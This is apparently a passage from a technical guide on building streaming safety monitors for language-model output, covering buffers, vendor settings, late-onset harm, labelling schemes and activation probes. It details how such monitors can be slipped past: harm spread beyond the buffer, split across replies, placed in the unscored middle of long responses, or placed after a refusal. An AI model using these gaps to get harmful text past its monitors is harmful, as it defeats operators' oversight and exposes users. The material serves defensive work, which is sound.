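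A buffer gives the gate a little more text to check before each release, which helps only if the extra text makes the harm recognisable. Suppose the assistant puts the four digits into an essay about locks, 100 tokens apart. By the time it writes the last digit, 9, the first three have already left the 40-token buffer. Even if the gate fires immediately and withholds the 9, the user already has the other three. The measured exposure is still zero, because it is counted from the onset, which is at the last digit.

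The buffer would have to hold more than 300 tokens to keep the first digit off the screen until the last one arrives. At 80 tokens a second, that would delay the text by nearly four seconds. Setting the breach point at an earlier digit would make the gate fire sooner, but it would also stop some harmless responses that contain the same digits.

Holding back the whole response would solve the problem for the essay. It would not help with a code split across four replies, because the user sees the first reply before the second begins. It also would not help with a code disguised in words that can be understood only by reading the request.

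### What providers offer

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same two modes as AWS, blocking by default or filtering in the background. With background filtering, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or about three seconds of output at 80 tokens per second.

Microsoft warns that users may see harmful content in this mode that the default would have blocked, and strongly recommends safeguards such as redacting text after a late signal. It advises customers to keep the default if their application cannot remove text from the screen. It also warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover material the filter flags late. A further limitation of Amazon's background mode is that it cannot mask sensitive information.

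NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to an application, has a riskier default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, once developers turn on streaming for output checks, the toolkit collects 200 tokens, sends them to the user, and then checks them together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. If the check fails, the stream ends, but the user has already received the chunk. In the sequence NVIDIA describes, the user waits for the chunk to fill either way, so sending it before the check saves only the time the check takes.

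Developers can reverse the order with one setting. NVIDIA says the user then never sees blocked content, which is true of the chunk that fails, but the user still sees any harmful text in earlier chunks that passed. With the default sizes, each check reads at most 250 tokens. If the four digits of the door code are 100 tokens apart, they span about 300 tokens, so no single check includes them all.

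Google's checking service, Model Armor, added text streaming as a preview feature on 12 May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* describes a buffered mode, which collects all the chunks and checks them together, and a real-time mode, which checks each chunk separately. Only the buffered mode has a length limit. Applications using real-time mode should avoid very small chunks, because a code split across two chunks may not be recognisable in either.

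Chunk sizes differ widely among other products:

- For agents on Amazon's service, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, or about 12 tokens.
- Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* uses a buffer of 50 tokens as its example. A smaller buffer lets the gateway reject a response sooner but requires more calls to the checking service. The policy checks only requests unless the operator changes a setting.
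- In its blocking mode, the DefenseClaw gateway from Cisco holds the first 1,024 bytes by default, then scans whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters. These scans during the stream look only for fixed patterns and do not use a language model as a judge.
- F5's *Streaming support* describes a service that returns the whole response in one piece, even to applications that ask for a stream. This removes the effect of live typing.

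Delays give developers a reason to turn blocking off. When Microsoft (2023) announced background filtering, customers had to apply to use it, but the company now offers it to everyone. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers whose text arrives slowly and in large chunks, lists switching to the background filter as a fix that some developers have reported. The text then flows smoothly, but users see it before the filter has checked it. The page also suggests smoothing the text with a function in the application, which leaves the blocking filter in place.

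## Prepare for harm that follows a harmless opening

A release buffer keeps harmful text from the user only if the gate's score crosses the threshold once the harm begins. The score may not cross it in a late-onset response, because a gate can learn to score the request and largely ignore the response.

A response may open harmlessly by restating the question, adding a caveat, giving a general overview, setting up a role-play or producing long filler. It may also refuse and then comply. For example, the assistant might write that it can't give out door codes, explain why offices use them, and then give the code, 4719.

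Opening refusals are especially misleading because they are usually a sign of a safe response. *UNMASK* (2026) found that, in safety data that mark responses as preferred or rejected, responses that opened with an apology or refusal had 15.6 times the odds of being preferred. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether apologies sway language models that grade the safety of responses, and concluded that such graders are not robust to surface features. A gate trained on similar data may therefore give a low harm score to everything that follows a refusal. Lenin and colleagues report that an earlier HaloGuard model missed harmful responses that began with a one-sentence refusal.

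### Ordinary training data reward a shortcut

Lenin and colleagues assembled 478,532 responses for the first of HaloGuard 2.0's two training phases. Of these, 144,721 were unsafe, but only 3,122 of the unsafe responses (2.2%) contained any safe text before the harm. Many of the unsafe responses came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering a harmful request immediately.

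The gate reads the request and scores every token of the response, and training reduces its average error over those tokens. When nearly every unsafe response in the training data is unsafe from its first token, the correct label almost never changes partway through, so the gate can reduce its error without learning to find where harm begins. It can avoid much of the error by scoring the request, since most harmful responses follow harmful requests.

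This shortcut was imperfect even on the training data. The corpus includes 264,059 responses to requests in its harmful category, so at least 45% of those responses must be safe. But many safe responses to harmful requests are refusals, which are usually recognizable from the first few words. A gate that judged only the request and the opening words would probably do well on this corpus but be badly prepared for harm that follows a harmless opening.

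Classifiers differ in how much they depend on the request. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on requests together with full responses, then withheld the responses during testing. Four still reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 with the response. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, did barely better than guessing from the request alone, with an AUPRC of 0.052 compared with about 0.036 for guessing. With the response, its AUPRC rose to 0.885, the best of the five. Mishra and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies on responses because its developers designed it to judge them. This can't be the whole explanation, because WildGuard, one of the other four, was also designed to judge responses.

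Hiding the request from the gate would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove context that the gate needs. For example, "Sure, here is the recipe" could introduce a recipe for a cake or a poison, and the request helps distinguish the two.

### Two responses to the same request

A matched pair of responses to the same request can show whether a gate uses the response. For example, a visitor might ask how to get in by the side door after six. Both responses start by describing the door and the building's opening hours in much the same words, but one ends by sending the visitor to reception and the other ends by giving the door code. A gate that scores only the request has to treat them the same way.

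Lenin and colleagues tested the gate from the first phase, which they call the base guard, on 332 such pairs. In each pair, the unsafe response turned harmful partway through and the safe one never did. They finalized the test set before generating any data for the second phase, and none of the test requests appeared in training.

| Base guard fired on | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe response only | 13.9% | Correct |
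| Both responses | 45.8% | False alarm on the safe response |
| Neither response | 40.4% | Missed harm |
| The safe response only | 0% | Both verdicts wrong |

The gate fired on about 60% of the unsafe responses and 46% of the safe ones, but the last row shows that it never fired on only the safe response in a pair. If its verdicts on the two responses had been independent, it would have done so in about 18% of pairs, or roughly 61 of the 332. A perfect gate would also have a zero in that row, but this gate made too many errors for accuracy to explain it. The zero therefore implies that something common to both responses largely determined both verdicts.

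Lenin and colleagues conclude that this common factor is the request. The two responses also share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the pair counts alone can't rule out a gate that reacts to alarming words. But the timing supports their conclusion. On the unsafe responses, the gate first fired a median of 40 tokens before the onset. In tests of an intermediate version of the gate on public benchmarks, 37.4% of its false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. Its score at the first token was 0.59 on safe responses it flagged and 0.24 on safe responses it didn't. A single token contains very little information about a response, so most of that difference must come from the request.

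A simple model of the score would produce the same pattern. Suppose the request sets the starting score and harmful text adds a little to it. The gate then never fires on the safe response alone. It fires on both responses if the request alone pushes the score over the threshold, and on neither if the request leaves the score far below it. The harmful text makes a difference only when the score starts just below the threshold, and then the gate fires on the unsafe response alone.

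Ordinary benchmark scores don't show this problem. If a gate fires 40 tokens before the harmful content starts, the benchmark counts the response as caught, and the user sees none of the harm. But in other conversations, the same gate stops a safe answer to an alarming question and lets the code through when a visitor innocently asks where to take a parcel.

The 13.9% is good evidence of the shortcut, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on everyday traffic, because the researchers designed the pairs to be difficult. The same pipeline later produced the training data for the second phase, which gives gates trained on those data an advantage over the base guard.

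### Other gates fire early too, but not always

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 responses in which the harmful passage was easy to locate and had people mark the first harmful token. Two existing gates, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and Li and colleagues' monitor, systematically fired too early. Fang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, say the gates had overfit to keywords rather than to the request. Their timing test had no matched safe responses, so it can't show which explanation is right.

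According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version of Qwen3Guard has separate outputs for the request and for the tokens of the response. The shortcut is still possible if the output for the response can depend on the request.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports more encouraging results for its own gate, ToRA. On a set of unsafe responses, the median of ToRA's highest score was 0.002 before the harmful passage and 0.984 after its onset. Qwen3Guard-Stream also did reasonably well in the paper's comparison on 813 unsafe responses, with a median detection 7 tokens after the onset at a 5% false-alarm rate. Fang and colleagues used different responses and may have used a different threshold, so the two papers' results don't necessarily conflict. A builder therefore has to test for the shortcut in the gate and at the threshold they will use.

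### Build pairs that the request cannot separate

As a remedy, Lenin and colleagues trained the gate on more safe responses about sensitive topics, relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points. The gate appeared to have started classifying whole topics as safe, still without distinguishing responses by their details.

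*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) gives a similar explanation for filters that detect attacks in requests. If the training data contain no harmless examples that look like attacks, training never penalises the filter for rejecting such examples.

For the second phase, Lenin and colleagues therefore paired every safe response with an unsafe one that answers the same request, with similar vocabulary and length, but adds content that would help someone do harm. An independent judge checked both labels before a pair entered the corpus. The corpus contains 106,043 responses, about half of them unsafe.

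The same language model also has to write both twins. In an early version of the corpus, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Training on this corpus raised the gate's accuracy on the matched pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but raised its F1 on six public benchmarks by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to writing style, because the gate could learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of whether it was harmful. A high score on matched pairs therefore doesn't prove that a gate has learned to judge responses by their content, especially if the training and test pairs come from the same pipeline.

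In the new corpus, 51.2% of the unsafe responses have a safe opening. The pipeline generates the opening and the harmful continuation separately and then joins them, so the researchers know exactly where the harm begins. In the first corpus, they estimated this point by asking a judge model to quote the earliest harmful passage. When two judges disagreed about a response, the researchers left it out of the loss.

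If the style changes where two pieces of text are joined, the gate could learn another shortcut, which is to treat the change as a sign of harm. A builder can reduce this risk by assembling some safe responses from two pieces in the same way, so that the training examples include joins that aren't followed by harm.

A small experiment in *Run One, Get Two* suggests that onset labels mainly improve timing. ToRA trained with onsets supplied by another model caught 83.6% of unsafe responses at a 5% false-alarm rate, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A version trained without those onsets caught 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens. The second result comes from a single training run, so the small difference in detection may be noise. The 20-token difference in delay is much larger, and amounts to a quarter of a second of harmful text at 80 tokens a second.

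### Weight the onset and average the models

The training loss, which measures the gate's error, also gives more weight to the text around the onset. For each token t, let yₜ be the correct label, pₜ the gate's score and wₜ the weight. HaloGuard 2.0 minimises

loss = Σ wₜ CE(yₜ, pₜ) / Σ wₜ

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the gate assigned to the correct label. The weight is λ for tokens within 16 positions of the onset in a response that changes from safe to unsafe, and 1 for all other tokens.

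In the second phase, λ is 3. Suppose a 200-token response gives the door code at token 120. The 33 tokens around the onset make up 16.5% of the response, but the weighting raises their share of the response's loss to about 37%. In the first phase λ was 5, but this could have little effect because fewer than 1% of all responses changed from safe to unsafe. One of several alternatives to this loss is to choose more training prefixes from around the onset, as *SentGuard* does.

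Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the base guard on the new corpus alone. This corrective model did worse than the base guard on the benchmarks. In an earlier round of the work, its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on the six benchmarks, was 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the base guard. Training from scratch on both corpora together gave 70.7. The researchers explain that the corrective model no longer relied on the request in the same way, but its scores fell in a narrower range, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before.

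Their solution was to average the two models. For every parameter θ, meaning every number that training adjusts,

θ(released) = ½ θ(base) + ½ θ(corrective)

This produces one model that needs no more compute to run than either of the originals. Its macro F1 is 83.6, and it raises 912 false alarms on the benchmarks, down from 1,465. It improved most on XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest, which contain many safe responses to alarming requests. One would expect this pattern if the gate had become less dependent on the request.

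However, averaging brings back some of the base guard's weakness. Lenin and colleagues compared several mixtures in an earlier round, using the same firing rule for each.

| Model in that earlier round | Onset recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

Onset recall measures how well the gate catches harm that starts partway through a response. The corrective model's onset recall is 25 points higher than the average's, but its F1 is 4.7 points lower. Out of every 1,000 late-onset responses like those in the test, the average would miss 524 and the corrective model would miss 274.

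The average looks better on F1 partly because, as Lenin and colleagues observe, nearly all harmful responses in typical datasets are harmful from the first token. On a benchmark drawn from such data, catching late harm raises a gate's score only slightly, so an operator who chooses a model by F1 may reject the one that catches more late harm. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the corrective model a larger share of the average if late harm matters more than overall F1.

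They don't report matched-pair accuracy for the released model, so it isn't clear how much of the shortcut remains. Testing on their own pairs would also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because it trained on data from the same pipeline. SingStreamBench, a test set in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), would be a fairer test. It puts complex safe openings before some of its harmful responses.

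The benchmark gains are probably also somewhat inflated. Lenin and colleagues work at Astroware, which develops the gate, and they used its errors on the six benchmarks to design the corrective data. A review of 3,107 errors made by an intermediate model found that about two thirds were real mistakes, while others reflected wrong benchmark labels or disagreements about policy. The researchers grouped the real mistakes by type and generated new training responses for each type. They blocked exact copies of the benchmark responses from the corpus and screened for near-copies, but they still trained the gate to avoid the kinds of mistakes that those benchmarks expose.

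They also chose the gate's thresholds using the benchmarks. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other, F1 fell slightly, from 83.6 to 83.3. That check doesn't cover the choice of training data, which they based on errors from the benchmarks as a whole. The model's weights are public, so other researchers can test it on new responses.

Even on these benchmarks, the released gate misses 19.5% of harmful responses, compared with 30.2% for the base guard. On WildGuardTest, however, the miss rate rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%, and F1 improved only because the false alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%.

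The evidence on late harm is also limited to English. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 trains on data with only one label per response, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including any harmless opening. Its F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages measures how well it classifies responses, not whether it flags them at the right point.

### Cover the middle of a long response

Even an accurate gate may miss a harmful passage if the passage falls outside its input window. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, including the policy text, the request and the response. For longer responses, it scores a window at the beginning of the response and another at the end, and uses the higher score where they overlap. It needs both because the first would miss harm that follows a long filler passage, and the second would miss harm near the beginning.

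Lenin and colleagues say that the two windows cover roughly twice the training length. If the policy text and request take up 512 tokens in each window, as in the paper's speed test, each window has room for 1,536 tokens of the response, and the two together cover at most 3,072. In a 5,000-token response, the 1,928 tokens in the middle receive no score. If the door code is there, neither window contains it, so the gate can't detect it, however well it learned to recognise late harm. Taking the maximum of the two windows' scores doesn't help either.

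A response in progress has no end yet, although this description assumes one. If the gate treats the newest token as the end, the tail window moves forward as the model writes and eventually covers each passage. But moving the window takes extra computation. The gate's stored state reflects all the text it has read, so dropping the oldest text means rereading the rest of the window. An operator should find out how often the window moves, because it will skip text if it moves too far between checks.

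Overlapping windows cover the middle more reliably. FriendliAI's *HaloGuard1 Gen 4B* describes this kind of monitor for HaloGuard 1.0, Astroware's earlier guard for requests. The monitor slides a window along inputs of any length. If each window on a response holds 1,536 tokens and starts 768 tokens after the previous one, any passage of up to 768 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. A 5,000-token response then needs six windows instead of two, so the gate does about three times as much work. The monitor can still miss harmful content spread over a longer distance if no single window contains enough of it.

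The position of a passage may matter even when a monitor reads the whole text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that language models detect harmful content most reliably at the beginning of a long input, although in longer inputs they sometimes detect it equally well in the middle. *AprielGuard* (2025) tests a moderation model on harmful material hidden in long, otherwise harmless text. A builder can run a similar test by placing the door code at regular intervals through a long response, including the part between the head and tail windows, and recording where the gate stops firing.

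## Label and train the monitor on every prefix

Lenin and colleagues built many of their training responses from two pieces, so they know where the harm starts in those responses. Most datasets have only one label per response, which records whether the finished text is harmful. A gate trained on such data must still give a usable score at every token, even though most tokens have no label.

### Why the score settles at one half

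Suppose the training data contain the matched pair about the side door, and both responses begin with the same 150 tokens. The one that ends at reception has the label 0, and the one that gives the code has the label 1. If the builder copies each response's label to all its tokens, every token of the shared prefix appears twice in training, once with each label. For a score p, the cross-entropy on these two copies is

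−log p − log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest at p = 0.5, so the gate learns to give harmless text a score of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use a pair like this to explain why ordinary cross-entropy is poorly suited to streaming.

If the mix of training responses changes, the score changes to match the share of harmful ones among those that begin this way. Copied labels therefore train the gate to estimate q, the chance that the finished response will be harmful, as it is in the training data rather than in live traffic. If only one in 500 live responses with this opening gave the code, the correct forecast would be 0.002. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a related effect in a classifier for finished text. Doubling the share of safe examples in a balanced training set made the classifier pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged.

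Sharma and colleagues trained the first Constitutional Classifiers this way, pushing the score at each prefix towards the label of the full response. The method makes no assumption about where harm begins, but it does assume that a given opening leads to harm about as often in training as in use. Late-onset responses can break that assumption. The more of them a builder adds to the training data, the higher the gate scores harmless openings. A threshold well above 0.5 would let the opening in the example through, but other openings will have different scores.

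### Label sentences and words

Finer labels would remove the conflict. Li and colleagues created them for FineHarm, their dataset of about 29,000 responses. They first compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained and an uncensored version of the same model, and then asked a strong language model to mark the harmful words, but when they inspected the results, neither method had produced reasonable labels. They settled on a simpler rule, in which a language model labels each sentence and the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence count as harmful. In harmful responses to harmful requests, this rule marks 46% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words.

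The rule can mislabel the door code example. In "The code for the side door is 4719", it labels "code" and "door" harmful, although they come before the secret. It labels the number harmless if the software treats numerals as a separate part of speech. A gate trained on these labels could fire too early and learn little from the digits. The *SingProbe Technical Report* found substantial noise in FineHarm's labels on manual inspection. It argues that harm often depends on how words combine, so a single token may have no stable label.

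Li and colleagues also dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the response label. They kept 12,837 of 14,064 harmful responses but only 16,245 of 29,564 harmless ones. If this filter explains the whole difference, it removed 45% of the harmless responses because at least one sentence was labelled harmful. These probably included warnings and quotations, which a gate must be trained on to learn not to block them. The filter also removes harmful responses in which no single sentence is labelled harmful. For example, if the assistant gives one digit in each of four sentences and the labelling model judges each sentence separately, the filter drops the response.

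The gate trained on FineHarm is called the Streaming Content Monitor. It scores each token, and during training a second scorer judges the whole response from its last token. Both scorers use the same features, so the response labels also influence the token scores. The training loss is

loss = α L(token) + (1 − α) L(response) + β L(logic)

The first two terms are cross-entropies on the token and response labels, and α and β set the balance. The third links the two scorers:

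L(logic) = −log(1 − r + rm)

Here r is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score. The term enforces the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. If r is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the term is 1.27, and raising m to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. If r is 0, the term is 0 whatever the token scores are, so it does nothing to prevent false alarms. Removing the term from the largest version of the monitor lowered recall from 97.2% to 92.4% and the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 0.7%.

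Li and colleagues' results are good evidence for training on partial text. Their monitor's macro F1 was between 95.6% and 97.9% for three model sizes, and it stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. Classifiers of the same sizes trained on complete responses had a macro F1 of only 78.6% to 88.8% when applied to prefixes, and the largest stopped 37% of harmless responses.

The 18% is weaker evidence about late harm because, like *SentGuard*'s figures for early detection, it measures position from the start of the response instead of from the onset of harm. The test responses also come from FineHarm, where harmful words are spread fairly evenly through a response, so many responses turn harmful early. In tests reported in *PGuard* (2026), which presents a competing monitor, the 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged 0.782 across eight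 test sets.

### Label the text so far

A judge can instead read the first sentence, then the first two, and so on until the prefix breaks the policy. The *SingProbe Technical Report* uses this method to mark onsets in its test set, and *SentGuard*'s training labels follow a similar principle. If four sentences each contain one digit, the first three prefixes are safe and the fourth is unsafe. The labels therefore match L, the latched verdict, to the nearest sentence. Labeling a 20-sentence response takes at most 20 calls to the judge.

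*PGuard* divides text into segments and trains the score at selected positions near the end of each one. By then the gate has read most of the segment, so the label for a sentence containing the door code no longer affects the score at "door". *PGuard* does not directly train the scores between these positions.

Both methods can represent harm that starts late in a response, and cumulative prefixes can also represent harm divided among sentences. Both methods fail when the judge doesn't recognise the harm, so the judge should also read the request in case the response is disguised.

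### Search for the first unsafe token

The developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream looked for the boundary at the token level. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, they had a model write several continuations of each prefix and used the share that were unsafe as the prefix's risk score. A language model then verified the result.

The share of sampled continuations that are unsafe estimates q. In the earlier example, q is 0.09 after "The code for the side door is". Ten continuations sampled from that point would include no unsafe ones 39% of the time, so a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Once the assistant starts giving the digits, about nine in ten continuations are unsafe, so a label based on sampling alone could put the boundary before the breach. A judge that reads only the prefix can correct this, because a prefix with only three of the digits does not yet contain a working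 code.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. With ten continuations from every prefix of a 200-token response, the model generates 2,000 continuations, or about 200,000 tokens, to label one response. A builder could avoid most of this sampling by testing the middle of the response and repeatedly halving the part that contains the boundary, but this works only if the risk rises once and stays high.

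The method assumes that the sampled continuations resemble what the protected model would write. If the sampling model has strong safety training, it may refuse after an opening that the protected model would have followed with the code, and the boundary will come too late. A sampling model without safety training may write harmful content after almost any opening, which puts the boundary too early. Disguised content is a problem with either model, because the judge has to recognise the harm in each continuation.

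### Read the model's own activations

The methods in the rest of this section don't need token labels, and their developers apply them to the internal workings of a language model. As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

pₜ = σ(W·aₜ + b)

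where aₜ contains the activations at token t, σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and training sets W and b without changing the language model. The activations depend on the request and on everything written so far, so the probe gets that context without rereading the text.

A probe adds very little arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The slowdown also depends on how the server runs the probe and collects its scores. In *PGuard*, the simplest probe initially reduced the throughput of three models by 2.4% to 3.7%. Combining small operations and skipping scores that nobody would read lowered the loss to between 0.2% and 1.2%.

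A probe can be nearly as accurate as a separate classifier. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues' probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made fairly different errors, and a weighted average of their outputs did better than either alone.

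Probes can also keep a memory of earlier activations. *PGuard* compared a probe that scores each token separately with two that carry information forward. On one model, the average F1 for responses was 0.795 for the probe without memory, 0.833 for one that used a set of moving averages, and 0.860 for one that used a small recurrent network, which updates its memory at each token.

A probe works only with the model it was trained for, and the operator needs access to that model's activations. A company that uses someone else's model through an API usually doesn't have this access. The training responses can come from other models, though. When *Kelp* trained probes for Qwen3-8B this way, responses from a larger model in the same family worked almost as well as Qwen3-8B's own, while those from a Llama model worked noticeably worse.

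### Give the highest scores the most weight

Cunningham and colleagues keep one label per response but change how much each token counts in training. Let zₜ be the probe's output before σ, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. An output of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5. They minimise

loss = Σ wₜ CE(y, σ(zₜ)), with wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where y is the label for the whole response and CE is the cross-entropy. The smaller τ is, the more the highest scores dominate. They set it to 1.

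For example, a 200-token response might give the door code after 150 tokens, with z at −4 (a score of 0.018) for the first 150 tokens and 4 (a score of 0.982) afterwards. With equal weights, the loss is about 3.0, nearly all of it from the first 150 tokens, so training would raise their low scores even though those scores are correct. With the new weights, those tokens have only 0.1% of the total weight, and the loss is about 0.02.

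Suppose a safe response of the same length has z = 4 at one token and −4 at all the others. The loss is 0.04 with equal weights but 3.8 with the new weights. The new loss therefore penalises low scores in a harmful response only lightly, but penalises even one high score in a safe response heavily, which suits a gate that stops at the first high score.

The method assumes that part of a harmful response looks more harmful than the rest, but the label doesn't identify that part. If all the scores start out similar, training on a harmful response initially raises the scores for its opening as much as those for its ending. Only training on safe responses with similar openings lowers the opening scores again. Matched pairs supply these safe responses. Without these pairs, the probe could learn to detect the topic of the request and still achieve a low loss.

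Averaging over 16 tokens adds the assumption that harm lasts for a while. If the probe outputs 10 on each of the door code's four tokens and −4 on the other 12 tokens in the window, the average is −0.5 and the score stays below one half. The probe can still catch the code if its output stays high after the last digit, but it has difficulty catching short pieces of harm scattered through a response. Even so, in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, removing either part of the method let more attacks through, and removing both let through the most.

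The *SingProbe Technical Report* points out a weakness in these weights. They depend on the probe's own scores, which mean little at the start of training, so a token that happens to start with a high score can receive far too much weight. SingProbe uses

wₜ ∝ exp(βpₜ/T), with β = min(1, s/c)

where pₜ is the score, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and T and c are settings. While the scores are all similar, β is close to 0 and every token counts about equally. As they spread out, β rises towards 1 and high scores gain weight. Since pₜ lies between 0 and 1, no token can have more than e^(1/T) times the weight of another. That limit is 2.7 for T = 1 and about 22,000 for T = 0.1, so a builder who sets T too high will still train the opening towards the wrong label.

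The report compares the losses using the same data, base model and probe design. Token-level AUC, averaged over three test sets, was 0.923 with equal weights and 0.948 with either Cunningham and colleagues' weights or SingProbe's. Giving high scores more weight helped, but SingProbe's protection against early noise made almost no difference on this measure.

### Fix the two ends of the response

*Kelp* makes a stronger assumption, that harmful responses begin harmlessly and stay harmful once they have turned. It trains the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gives the last ten the response's label. Two penalties shape the scores throughout the response:

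L(change) = mean of |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

L(fall) = mean of max(0, pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The first term penalises any change in the score and the second penalises falls, so together they favour a single rise. The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction in L(fall), which would penalise rises in the harmful score and contradict the paper's description. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

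The penalties are the same whether the score rises from 0 to 1 at token 15 or at token 180, so the timing depends on what the probe can learn from the activations. This may explain why the *SingProbe Technical Report*'s reproduction of this loss had the highest response-level AUC of the methods compared (0.991) but the lowest token-level AUC (0.919).

The assumption fits a late-onset response well, but not a response that gives the door code immediately, because training labels those tokens harmless. If a response has fewer than 20 tokens, the two labelled ends overlap, and in a harmful response some tokens receive both labels. Harm followed by a long harmless ending is also difficult, since the probe has to retain evidence of the harm until the last ten tokens.

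### Select features without token labels

Fang and colleagues argue that a classifier for finished text already contains the information a gate needs, because it must accumulate evidence as it processes the text. Their method, NExT-Guard, uses a sparse autoencoder to look for this information. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features are often easier to interpret than the original activations.

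The method starts with complete conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It finds each feature's highest value in each conversation, then calculates how well those peaks separate the two groups:

sⱼ = (mean peak in unsafe − mean peak in safe) / (SD in unsafe + SD in safe)

If a feature's peaks average 3 in unsafe conversations and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, then s is 2.5/2 = 1.25. The method keeps the features with the highest s, typically 32 of them. As the model writes each token, the method multiplies each feature's current value by its s and adds the results to get the token's score.

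Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, but it still needs a sparse autoencoder. In their abstract they describe using a publicly available one, but in describing their experiments they mention training one. A builder would therefore need to train an autoencoder if no suitable one already exists for the model.

Taking the peak assumes that harm shows up strongly at a particular word or phrase. If the four digits are scattered through an essay, there may be no single token that activates a relevant feature strongly enough. The selection can also favour features that represent a topic rather than harm if the unsafe conversations cover different topics from the safe ones.

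The evidence so far is mixed. Fang and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.3% on three sets of responses. *PGuard* ran the method on Qwen3-8B and got an average of 63.4% across eight sets. On the three sets that both used, *PGuard* reports 77% to 80%, not far below the 80% to 85% that Fang and colleagues report for the same model. The low average comes mainly from the other five. On XSTest, where many safe responses answer alarming requests, the method raised false alarms on 58.4% of the safe responses. This would make sense if the features track topics, but *PGuard* also had to choose its own settings, and a poor threshold could have the same effect.

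### A score at every token is not always a verdict

A probe produces a score at every token, even where its training never tested that score. In an experiment in *Kelp*, a probe with memory was trained only on the label at the end of each response. Its F1 on the WildGuard test set was 0.84 when judged by its final score, but 0.51 when any token could stop the response. With the anchored loss, the same design had an F1 of 0.85 by its final score and 0.83 when any token could stop the response. The language model's activations were the same in both cases, so the earlier scores became usable only because the training covered them.

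The anchored loss wasn't enough without the memory. A simple probe that looked only at the current token had an F1 of 0.50 when any token could stop the response, and training it with the anchored loss lowered this to 0.41. That loss requires the probe to keep its score high after the harm has passed, which the simple probe may have been unable to do.

A signal in the activations can also represent different things. After "The code for the side door is", a high score might reflect the topic, the chance that the digits come next, or an incorrect signal that the code has already appeared. Copying the full response's label to every prefix tends to train the monitor to predict harmful content, while labelling each prefix by everything it contains tends to train it to assess the text so far. FineHarm's word labels encourage neither, because they return to harmless after a harmful sentence ends.

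A builder can check for this problem by calculating F1 from the final score and again from the highest score in each response. A large gap means the scores from the middle of responses aren't reliable enough to use for stopping a response. A small gap doesn't show that the gate fires at the right point. Testing that requires responses where the onset of harmful content is known.

None of these methods can catch harm that the labels leave out. If a code is split across four replies, each label has to cover the whole conversation up to that point, or the gate will learn to pass all four replies.

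### Choose by labels, access and cost

Cumulative prefix labels are probably the best starting point for a builder who can afford the judge, because they directly mark where the harm begins and work with any gate. If only response labels are available, weighting the highest scores is the best-supported way to locate harm, provided the data include safe responses that open like the harmful ones.

| Labels available | Method | Access to the protected model | Main cost | Content that breaks it |
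|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per response | Copy the label to every token | None with a separate gate | Running the gate | Harmless openings that lead to harm more often than in training |
| One per response | Give the highest scores more weight | Activations, if the gate is a probe | Safe responses with similar openings | Harm in short, scattered pieces |
| One per response | Fix both ends and penalise falls | Activations, if the gate is a probe | A probe with memory | Harm in the first few tokens |
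| One per conversation | Select sparse features | Activations | A sparse autoencoder, if none exists | Harm that no single phrase expresses |
| One per sentence | Mark content words and train with both kinds of label | None with a separate gate | One labelling pass and a separate gate | Harm divided among sentences |
| One per cumulative prefix | Train on the text so far | None with a separate gate | Up to one judge call per sentence | Disguised harm that the judge misses |
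| One per response, plus sampled continuations | Search for the first unsafe token | Ability to continue its responses, or a similar model | Up to thousands of continuations per response | Attacks that the sampling model would refuse |

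## Turn token scores into a decision to stop

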